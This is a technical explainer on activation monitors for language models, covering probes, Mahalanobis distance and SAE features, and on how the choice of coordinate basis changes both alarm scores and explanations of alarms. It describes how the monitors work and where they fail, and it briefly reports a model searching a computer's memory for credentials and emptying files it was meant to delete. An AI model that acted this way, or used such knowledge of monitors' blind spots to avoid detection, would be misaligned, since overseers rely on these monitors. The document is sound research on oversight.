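# How the choice of basis changes the explanation of an activation monitor's alarm

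## Explaining an alarm by naming dimensions

An activation monitor reads a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output, and raises an alarm when they look abnormal or dangerous. Developers of large language models use such monitors to catch misuse, and researchers use them to look for cheating or deception that does not show in a model's text. An alarm means only that the monitor's score passed a threshold, so analysts often explain it by naming the neurons, directions or learned features that contributed most to the score. How far such an explanation can be trusted depends partly on the analyst's choice of coordinates, because the same activations can be described exactly in many coordinate systems.

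Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a monitor attached. The monitor flags a response, and next to the score the engineer on duty sees the note "neuron 2,760 contributed most". The engineer looks up other texts on which neuron 2,760 is strongly active, finds that many of them concern stolen passwords, and logs the response as a likely attempt at credential theft. This diagnosis depends on which neuron was listed first, but software that stored the same activations in different coordinates might have listed something else first, or shown nothing that stood out.

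### Activation vectors, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. The vector marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, "activations" can refer to at least two different lists of numbers. One is the residual stream, the vector that the layers read from and add their updates to as the model processes a token. The stream is therefore a running total, and none of its coordinates is reserved for a single component. The other list is inside the feed-forward block, or MLP, in each layer. The block multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately,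 and multiplies by another matrix to get its update. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the MLP neurons. A simple function of this type is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

People use "neuron" for both the coordinates of the residual stream and the hidden units of a feed-forward block. In Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and each feed-forward block has 14,336 hidden units, so "neuron 2,760" could be either. The case for treating it as a meaningful unit differs a good deal between the two.

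### How a monitor arrives at a score

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It has one learned weight for each coordinate of the activation vector $x$, and its raw score is

$$s = w^\top x + b,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ a constant. A further function squeezes $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Engineers fit the weights on examples that carry the label "harmful" or "harmless". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe of this form at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They average the raw score over a sliding window of tokens during training, since otherwise one freak token could flag a whole conversation. A linear score is already a sum with one term per coordinate, which makes it tempting to read each term as that coordinate's share of the alarm; other scores need a rule for dividing them.

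*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe, built at the developer Reflection AI, with about 350,000 trainable parameters. The probe compresses residual-stream vectors from selected layers, applies a nonlinear function, and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The score at one token therefore also depends on earlier tokens, so a list of the top coordinates at that token leaves out whatever the memory carried over.

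All probes of this type need examples of the bad behaviour. A distance monitor needs only normal data. It records the mean $\mu$ of normal activation vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. It then scores a new vector by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

which measures distance from the mean relative to the normal data's variances and correlations. A step in a direction where normal data vary widely counts for little, and the same step in a direction where they hardly vary counts for a lot.

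EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this on versions of Mistral 7B with a deliberate quirk. The models answered questions as accurately as they could when the prompt contained one set of names and followed an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained another. The researchers fitted the detector to easy questions with the accurate behaviour, then tested it on hard questions with names that were not in the fitting data. Detectors are usually scored by the chance that they rank a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.87, the best of the methods that judged each case without seeing the rest of the test set. It scored above 0.98 on most datasets but was unreliable on a few. The group also tried what it calls MLP activations, which are the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. These have the same width as the residual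 stream, and their coordinates are not MLP neurons.

A related design scores an activation vector by its reconstruction error. Engineers fit a model that compresses and rebuilds normal vectors, for example by keeping only the few directions along which normal data vary most. The model distorts unusual vectors when it rebuilds them, and the score is the squared length of the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one.

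Other monitors put the threshold on a learned feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction, with its strength, is a dictionary feature, and analysts label it by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. Anthropic described using this method on Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, the safety document published with the model in April 2026. It trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model's depth and picked out features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score in training by unintended means). The pipeline sampled transcripts from training, took each feature's highest activation in each one, and flagged the transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. The alarm comes with an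 explanation because the feature already has a label, but this means the dictionary is chosen before the alarm rather than when explaining it.

### Where developers use monitors, and what they do with an explanation

The main reason to monitor activations is that it takes little extra computation. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the computation required, while a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models. They also study a system that relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and uses a language model to classify the cases in between. This system used the language model about 8% of the time and made fewer errors than either method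 alone, though the error bars were wide.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes a similar arrangement against cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system then combines the results of both to decide whether to block the conversation. At Reflection AI, Alfano's team built its probe into vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models at scale. Throughput in SGLang fell by 0.6% in a test with 64 simultaneous users and one additional processor for the probe. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts.

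These systems escalate a conversation when its score crosses a threshold, and nobody has to know which coordinate raised the score. Explanations start to matter when people investigate the alarm.

In the Mythos Preview pipeline, another Claude model first grouped the flagged transcripts, and the pipeline dropped groups where a feature had fired for an innocuous reason, such as the monitored model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one episode, the monitored model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead, while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The missing tool turned out to be a bug in the training scenario. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline's named alarms had revealed.

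Anthropic had less success finding root causes. It had difficulty tracing changes in behaviour over the later stages of training to particular internal representations, partly because the effects of individual features often changed during that training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data for telltale phrases was enough to find the cause.

An engineer also can't tell from a good label whether to strengthen or weaken a feature to suppress a behavior. An early version of the model had searched a computer's memory for credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Researchers replayed the session and steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream. Weakening the feature suppressed the search. Moderately strengthening it did too, because the model more often refused the task outright.

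Demand for explanations of this kind will probably grow. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is focused on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for this focus is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If a name is at the top of the list only because of the choice of coordinates, an operator may dismiss a real alarm, search the wrong training data or alter the wrong part of the model.

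### Bases, rotations and dictionaries

A basis is a set of directions used to describe an activation vector, with one coefficient for each direction. For example, a transparent grid laid over a dot on a sheet of paper supplies two directions, and the dot's position on the grid gives its two coefficients. Rotating the grid about the origin changes the coefficients but doesn't move the dot. A rotation replaces one set of perpendicular unit directions with another and preserves all lengths and angles. An activation vector with 4,096 coordinates works the same way, but its basis can be rotated in many more ways.

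A privileged basis is one that the architecture or the training singles out, so that its directions behave differently from random ones. ReLU gives MLP neurons a privileged basis. It maps the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). If the axes are rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because ReLU gives different results in the two sets of axes, the axes in which the network applies it are special. The residual stream mostly adds vectors together, and addition works equally well in any basis. Whether training still gives the stream a privileged basis is an empirical question.

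Concepts need not line up with any basis, because a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, three arrows of length 1, drawn 120 degrees apart on the sheet of paper, can stand for three concepts, even though two numbers are enough to describe any point on the sheet. The arrows can't all be at right angles to one another, so a point at the tip of one also gives a reading of −0.5 along each of the others. Representing more concepts than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Many researchers think that language models rely on it heavily, though they disagree about how much.

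The set of arrows is a dictionary, and an SAE is trained to learn one from data. Each point has exactly one set of coefficients in a basis, but it can have many in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, so the same point can be explained in more than one way. For example, the tip of arrow A is "one unit of A", but it is also "two units of A, one of B and one of C", since equal amounts of all three cancel out. SAE training favours combinations of few arrows, which usually narrows the choice, but it does not settle which arrows belong in the dictionary.

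### A two-dimensional example

Real activation vectors are too long to follow by hand, so a small case will serve. Let a network have just two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$. On normal inputs each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8: when one is high, the other usually is too. Plotted on paper, the normal data form a narrow ellipse that runs from lower left to upper right. For these data the squared Mahalanobis distance works out as

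$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.6\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.36}.$$

If the normal data are Gaussian, 99% of them have a squared distance below 9.21, which the monitor uses as its threshold.

The point (2, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/0.36, or 11.11, so the monitor raises an alarm. Only about one in 260 normal points lies that far out. Neither coordinate is alarming by itself, since 2 is two standard deviations from the mean, which is high but not rare, and 0 is exactly average. The combination is unusual because $x_2$ is normally near 1.6 when $x_1$ is 2. The point (2, 2) is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 4.44, so it doesn't raise an alarm.

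An analyst who has to name one dimension might pick $x_1$, the only nonzero coordinate. Another might pick $x_2$, because it failed to rise when it should have. If the axes are turned clockwise by 45 degrees, the flagged point has two equal coordinates, (1.41, 1.41). The rotation changes the coordinates available to explain the alarm, but not the point or its score.

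## Checking whether the alarm score depends on the coordinates

In the two-dimensional example, rotating the axes did not change the squared Mahalanobis distance, which stayed at 11.11. But some monitors raise an alarm for an activation vector in one set of axes and not for the same vector in another. Asking which dimension caused the alarm then makes little sense, because the alarm itself depends partly on the coordinates.

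An engineer can check whether the alarm score depends on the coordinates by converting all the data, normal and suspicious alike, fitting the monitor again from scratch, and comparing each vector's new score with its old one. Refitting is necessary because any detector gives its old scores if someone first converts each vector back to the old coordinates. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, similarly calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if training on rotated examples and testing on a rotated input gives the same prediction as training and testing on the unrotated data.

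Each change of coordinates below has the form $x' = Ax$ for some matrix $A$. Rotation is the mildest, with $AA^\top = I$. Rescaling multiplies each coordinate by its own nonzero constant, for instance when an engineer standardises the activations. A general invertible linear map can also shear the space.

### The Mahalanobis distance and its regularised versions

The full Mahalanobis distance survives all of these changes. In the new coordinates the normal data have mean $A\mu$ and covariance $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the squared distance is

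$$(x-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A\,(x-\mu)$$

$$= (x-\mu)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,(x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The proof requires an invertible covariance matrix, which can be hard to get for a residual stream. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the engineer estimated it from 4,096 or fewer normal vectors. The usual fix is to add a small constant $\lambda$, called a ridge term, to every variance and invert $\Sigma + \lambda I$ instead. In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) score their detector this way and note that the invariance does not generally extend to the ridge version.

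Rotation still leaves the score unchanged, because $A\Sigma A^\top + \lambda I = A(\Sigma + \lambda I)A^\top$ whenever $AA^\top = I$, so the earlier proof still holds. The equation fails under rescaling. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the flagged point (2, 0) now scores 7.72, and the point (2.75, 2.75), which lies along the long axis of the ellipse, scores 7.96. Multiplying every activation by 10 while keeping $\lambda$ at 0.1 changes the scores to 11.06 and 8.40. This reverses the order of the two points, so no adjustment of the threshold can restore the old alarms.

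Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a common alternative, makes the added constant proportional to the average variance. The score then no longer depends on the overall unit, but it still depends on the relative scale of the coordinates. Standardising each coordinate before adding the ridge removes that dependence too, but the score is then no longer rotation invariant, because the result of standardising depends on the choice of axes.

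Detectors that keep only the top principal components, the directions of greatest variance, behave like the ridge version. Rotating the data rotates the components with it and leaves the score unchanged, but multiplying one coordinate by a large constant can push that coordinate into the top components and change the score. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), computes Mahalanobis distances with shrinkage inside such a subspace. Reconstruction error from a linear compression is also preserved by rotation but not by rescaling. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021) uses this kind of score, measuring a vector's distance from a flat surface fitted to the normal data.

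None of this covers nonlinear changes, such as dividing each vector by its length. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divided image models' activation vectors by various powers of their length. This kept every vector's direction but changed how well the same Mahalanobis procedure detected unfamiliar images.

### Linear probes

An existing linear probe is easy to convert to new coordinates. If the activations become $Ax$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, the weights become $(A^\top)^{-1}w$, and the score stays the same because $w^\top A^{-1}Ax = w^\top x$. A threshold on an SAE feature also remains valid if the engineer converts the SAE's weights.

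Retraining the probe in new coordinates can change the alarm score because of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting noise. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, and Ng proved that rotating the coordinates doesn't affect the predictions of a probe trained with it. Rotating both the data and the weights leaves every prediction unchanged. It also leaves the penalty unchanged, because a rotation preserves the length of the weight vector. Each candidate probe therefore does exactly as well in the original coordinates as its rotated version does in the new ones. Since the best probe is unique, retraining in the new coordinates produces the rotated version of the original probe.

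L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which depends on the axes. The weight vector (1, 0) has a penalty of 1. After a 45-degree rotation it is (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41. In 4,096 dimensions, the penalty on a probe that reads a single coordinate can grow 64-fold, so retraining will usually produce a different probe. Renumbering the coordinates does not change the penalty, as *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) points out, but few other rotations leave it unchanged. Rescaling affects both the L1 and L2 penalties, because a coordinate ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight and is therefore penalised less.

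L1's dependence on the basis is an advantage if only a few of the given coordinates carry the signal. Ng also proved that any rotationally invariant method can need a number of training examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even when only one coordinate matters, whereas for L1 the number grows only with the logarithm of the dimensions. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, L1 kept its error low with up to 1,000 inputs, while the error of L2 rose towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

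### Scores computed one coordinate at a time

A simple anomaly detector measures how many standard deviations each coordinate lies from its mean (its z-score) and raises an alarm if any z-score exceeds a threshold in size, such as 3. The point (2, 0) has z-scores of 2 and 0, so it raises no alarm. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with the ellipse of normal data, which has a variance of 1.8 along its long axis and 0.2 along its short one. The point's coordinates become 1.41 and 1.41, with z-scores of 1.05 and 3.16. The detector now raises an alarm, although neither the network nor the input has changed.

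The sum of the squared z-scores is called the diagonal Mahalanobis distance because it uses the variances on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ and ignores the correlations. It also depends on the coordinates. The sum is 4 in the original axes and 11.11 in the rotated ones, where it matches the full distance because the coordinates are uncorrelated.

Current monitors use this score. The one in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) takes the change in the residual stream from each layer to the next, scores it by diagonal Mahalanobis distance in the model's own coordinates, and combines the layers' scores with a Ledoit–Wolf covariance. Calibration takes 200 normal examples. In tests against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, the attacks' average success rate with the monitor was 0.9% on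 Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, though it also flagged about 15% of clean inputs. These are good results for so little data, and 200 examples are too few to estimate a full 4,096-dimensional covariance. But the scores depend on the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations, so rotating those coordinates before calibration would produce a different monitor.

Decision trees that split on one coordinate at a time have the same weakness. EleutherAI tried an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if few splits separate it from the rest. On the addition questions, its AUROC (the ranking chance described earlier) averaged 0.80 across the layers of Mistral 7B, against 0.90 for the full Mahalanobis distance. The gap can't be attributed to the basis alone, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

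The table shows which scores stay the same when an engineer converts the data and refits the detector. For methods with random steps, "yes" means the results have the same distribution.

| Detector | Rotation | Rescaling of separate coordinates | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Mahalanobis distance | yes | yes | yes |
| Mahalanobis distance with a ridge term | yes | no | no |
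| The same, after standardising each coordinate | no | yes | no |
| Mahalanobis distance within the top principal components | yes | no | no |
| Reconstruction error from principal components | yes | no | no |
| Linear probe with converted weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear probe retrained with L2 | yes | no | no |
| Linear probe retrained with L1 | no | no | no |
| Largest z-score, or diagonal Mahalanobis distance | no | yes | no |
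| Isolation forest | no | yes | no |
| Angle to the first principal component | yes | no | no |

The detector in the last row, from *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), compares the direction of a prompt's activation vector with the direction in which safe prompts vary most.

### Why the low-variance directions matter

The choice of ridge term may look like a technicality, but it acts on the part of the score that often does the detecting. Along the principal axes the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum,

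$$d^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the vector's offset from the mean along axis $i$ and $\lambda_i$ the variance of normal data there. (The principal axes are only one of many sets of directions that add up to the same distance, as *AP-OOD* (2026) shows.) In the example, the short axis of the ellipse accounts for 10 of the 11.11. A ridge of 0.1 cuts that term to 6.67 and barely touches the other.

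The idea that low-variance directions carry the signal goes back to work on image classifiers. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, took a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance, computed on its 512 final activations, could detect pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.939 with all 512 directions, 0.881 with the nine directions of greatest variance, and 0.941 with the other 503. The top nine were far more useful for classifying the photographs. A classifier using them was right 94.1% of the time, compared with 20.5% for one using the rest. An analyst who looks only at directions that matter for the network's normal task could therefore miss what set off the alarm.

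Recent work partly supports this. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, on activations from medical images. Scoring the reconstruction errors by Mahalanobis distance instead of plain length raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860. The relative increase in error from familiar to unfamiliar tissue images was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the others. But Janiak and colleagues removed principal directions from either end of the variance ranking and found that which directions are most useful depends on the model. One vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions, while some other models needed only a few high-variance ones.

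Discarding the low-variance directions may also help. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, argue that when a general-purpose model is applied to a narrow task, many directions go almost unused, and dividing by their tiny variances mostly amplifies noise. They kept just enough directions to explain 95% or 99% of the variance. Across three image models, this beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and plain Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. In EleutherAI's older tests on Mistral, however, restricting the distance to the top principal components lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.80, though the effect varied by task. AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.75 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

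Part of the disagreement may come from confusing neurons with directions. *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation* (2026) looks for anomalies in the high-variance neurons of vision-language models, on the grounds that neurons that hardly vary on normal data are usually dormant. Min and colleagues, by contrast, hold that the most telling anomalies appear in coordinates with low variance. Both claims are about single coordinates, but a direction can have low variance even when no neuron does. In the example, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and the direction with variance 0.2 is a combination of the two, so examining neurons one at a time would miss it.

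### EleutherAI's comparison of activations with attributions

A detector can also measure how the activations affect the model's answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared the two approaches on EleutherAI's quirky models, this time using Llama 3.1 8B as well as Mistral 7B. As before, they fitted the detectors to easy questions, here the easiest quarter, and tested them on the hardest quarter.

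For the attribution features they estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, were replaced by its average. Doing this for real would take a separate run for each head. Attribution patching approximates the effect as

$$\Delta S \approx (\bar{o} - o)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o},$$

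where $o$ is the head's output, $\bar{o}$ its average and $S$ the preference. The estimate doesn't depend on the coordinates of $o$, for the same reason as with the converted probe: the output picks up a factor $A$, the gradient picks up $(A^\top)^{-1}$, and the two cancel. What remains is a list with one number per head, and the architecture fixes the heads.

This did not produce better detectors overall. The table gives average AUROCs for detectors that scored each case without using the rest of the test set. The local outlier factor compares how densely normal points surround a vector with how densely they surround its neighbours.

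| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Averages hide large differences between models and tasks. In EleutherAI's first report, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral scored 0.57 with activations and 0.91 with attributions for the questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On Llama, nearly every method worked for arithmetic, but few worked for anything else. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces this partly to the Llama models' weaker quirks, though these models were still plainly quirky. The group stopped prioritizing the work.

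The comparison also happens to test the effect of changing coordinates. The researchers passed Llama's activations through a normalising flow, a trained nonlinear map with an inverse, whose outputs should be independent and of equal variance. Scoring the outputs on that assumption gave an AUROC of 0.581. Fitting a mean and a full covariance to the outputs instead gave 0.737, practically the same as on the raw activations. No theorem guarantees this match for a nonlinear map, and EleutherAI found it somewhat surprising.

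Across datasets and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the success of the local outlier factor on activations. The correlation was only 0.60 when the local outlier factor was applied to attributions instead. The attributions therefore probably carry some separate information, although simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve detection.

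*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) supplements a guard model (a language model trained to spot unsafe text) with the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how improbable the text is. This raised the average share of failures caught by 7 percentage points. On some test sets, including one on deception in function calls, every method caught less than 20% of failures.

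## Dividing one score among the dimensions

The full Mahalanobis distance and a linear probe with converted weights each give an activation vector the same score in any linear coordinates. Two engineers who store the activations in different coordinates will therefore get the same alarms. To name the dimension that caused an alarm, they have to divide the score among the dimensions, and the common rules for doing this give different shares in different coordinates. Some of the rules also give different shares from one another in the same coordinates.

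### Linear probes

A probe's raw score is the sum of the terms $w_ix_i$ plus a constant $b$. Rotating the axes changes both the weights and the activations, which changes the terms but not their sum. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and the activations are (3, 1), so the terms are 3 and 1. If the axes turn anticlockwise by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0), the activations become (2.83, −1.41), and the terms become 4 and 0. The first axis now lies along the weight vector, so its term accounts for the whole sum. An analyst can align an axis with any probe's weight vector, but the resulting explanation is only that the probe responded to the direction it was trained to detect.

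A share can also be larger than the score. The term for a unit direction $u$ is $(w\cdot u)(x\cdot u)$, and over all directions it ranges from $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-|w||x|)$ to $\tfrac12(w\cdot x+|w||x|)$. This range is wide relative to $w\cdot x$ when $w$ and $x$ are nearly perpendicular, as vectors with thousands of coordinates often are. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, then in some rotated basis one direction contributes 550% of the sum, another −450%, and the rest nothing.

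Another rotation gives every coordinate the same share. If the shares are unequal, one coordinate has an above-average share and another has a below-average share. A quarter turn in their plane gradually changes each share into the other, so at some angle the first coordinate's share equals the average. Keeping that coordinate fixed and repeating the step with the others makes all the shares equal.

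The terms $w_ix_i$ also use a baseline of zero. If a coordinate is always close to 50 and has a weight of 0.1, it adds about 5 to every score and may be the largest term for both harmless and harmful inputs. Measuring each coordinate from its mean $\mu_i$ avoids this. Each share is then $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, and the shares add up to the difference between this score and the average score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the same formula for the Shapley value of a linear model.

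For a linear probe, the choice of attribution method matters less than the choice of directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves that several measures of a linear readout's reliance on a direction are all zero exactly when the weight vector is perpendicular to that direction. Switching between these measures therefore can't make the probe's reliance on a direction appear or disappear.

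### Shapley shares of the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score contains products of different coordinates. Write $z=x-\mu$ for the deviation from the mean and $\omega_{jk}$ for the entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Then

$$d^2=\sum_j\sum_k \omega_{jk}\,z_jz_k,$$

and a term such as $\omega_{12}z_1z_2$ belongs to coordinates 1 and 2 jointly. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances*, divide these terms with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players earns together. The players here are the coordinates. The worth of a group of coordinates is the score of a vector that keeps their values and has the mean everywhere else. The rule adds the players one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the score on entering, and averages over all orders.

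With 4,096 coordinates there are $2^{4096}$ possible groups, but this score has a short cut. The term $\omega_{kk}z_k^2$ appears when coordinate $k$ enters. The pair of terms that adds up to $2\omega_{jk}z_jz_k$ appears when the second of $j$ and $k$ enters. Each of the two comes second in half of all orders, so each receives half of the amount. Collecting everything that coordinate $k$ receives gives

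$$\phi_k=z_k\sum_j\omega_{jk}z_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \phi=(x-\mu)\circ\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The monitor already computes $\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ on the way to the score, so the shares cost almost nothing. The same derivation works for a ridge version, with $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser justify the formula with three axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the score. Symmetry requires two coordinates to receive the same share if they add the same amount to every group. Monotonicity requires that a coordinate receive at least as large a share in one game as in another if it adds at least as much to every group in the first. Given the worth of each group, only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Other presentations replace monotonicity with two requirements: a coordinate that never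 adds anything receives nothing, and each coordinate's share in a sum of games is the sum of its shares in the individual games. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses a list of three axioms and notes that, for any two of them, some other attribution satisfies both.

In the two-dimensional example, the flagged point (2, 0) has $\Sigma^{-1}x=(5.56,-4.44)$, so its Shapley shares are 11.11 and 0. The second share is zero because $x_2$ is exactly at its mean. But $x_2$ is still involved in the alarm, because the point is unusual only in that $x_2$ did not rise with $x_1$.

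Shares can also be negative. The point (2, 1) has a score of 5, which divides into 6.67 for $x_1$ and −1.67 for $x_2$. The second share is negative because $x_2$ lies between its mean and the value that normally accompanies $x_1=2$. Resetting $x_2$ to its mean would raise the score to 11.11. The point (2, 1) is below the alarm threshold of 9.21, but the point (3, 1.5), which lies in the same direction, scores 11.25 with shares of 15 and −3.75, so $x_1$ accounts for 133% of the score that triggers the alarm.

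All these shares change when the axes rotate. The share of a unit direction $u$ is $(u\cdot z)(u\cdot\Sigma^{-1}z)$. For the point (2, 0), the first axis has a share of 11.11 before rotation. As the axes turn anticlockwise, its share falls, matching the second axis's share at about 26 degrees and reaching 1.11 at 45 degrees. Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser (2024), in *Robust Covariance Estimation and Explainable Outlier Detection for Matrix-Valued Data*, prove that shifting or rescaling individual variables leaves the shares unchanged, but that general linear maps can change them. They describe the shares as "tied to the original coordinate system".

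### The baseline

The Shapley formula above replaces missing coordinates with their means. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser count it as an advantage that the resulting vector's score equals the Mahalanobis distance of the remaining coordinates alone. The two are equal only if the remaining coordinates are uncorrelated with the missing ones. In the example, $x_1=2$ alone is two standard deviations from its mean and scores 4, but the vector with $x_1=2$ and $x_2$ at its mean is the flagged point, which scores 11.11.

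Filling in the missing $x_2$ with its predicted value, 1.6, does give a score of 4. The Shapley value with this conditional baseline gives 7.56 to $x_1$ and 3.56 to $x_2$. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows for linear models, a conditional baseline spreads credit over correlated features and can give as much to a feature the model doesn't use as to one it does. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that when a linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten inputs, the other seven still received nonzero shares. This is a serious defect if an analyst wants to know which dimensions a probe uses. It matters less for a distance monitor, because its score depends on the correlations.

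The choice of baseline can completely change which variables appear responsible. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser take five variables with mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the observation (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5). Its squared distance is 44.90, far above the threshold of 15.09. Measured from the mean, the Shapley shares are 0, −5.07, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84, so the last three variables appear responsible. Their second algorithm searches for values that would fit the rest of the observation and uses those as the baseline. Every coordinate of this baseline is between 2.04 and 2.27, and the shares become 34.89, 7.07, −0.86, 1.28 and 4.88, so the first two variables appear responsible. Both answers are reasonable, since the last three values are high compared with the population and the first two are low compared with the other three.

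### Whitening and the corr-max partition

Whitening avoids negative shares. It multiplies the deviation by a matrix $W$ with $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$, which gives a new vector $h=Wz$. On normal data the coordinates of $h$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the score is

$$d^2=z^\top W^\top Wz=h_1^2+h_2^2+\dots+h_p^2.$$

Every term is a square, so no share can be negative. The analyst still has to decide which original coordinate, if any, each $h_i$ stands for.

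In *Evaluating the Contributions of Individual Variables to a Quadratic Form*, Garthwaite and Koch (2016) choose the $W$ that maximizes the sum of the correlations between the original coordinates and their whitened partners. The solution, which they call the corr-max transformation, is $W=(D\Sigma D)^{-1/2}D$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example it turns (2, 0) into (2.98, −1.49), so the shares are 8.89 and 2.22. Each whitened coordinate has a correlation of 0.89 with its original coordinate. Garthwaite and Koch do not regard their partition as the only right answer, and they ask anyone who reports such shares to state the method.

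Infinitely many other matrices also whiten the data. If $W$ whitens the data and $Q$ is a rotation, $QW$ does too, because $(QW)^\top QW=W^\top Q^\top QW=W^\top W$. In *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) compare five common choices and find that each is optimal by some criterion. One of them, ZCA-cor, is the same as corr-max.

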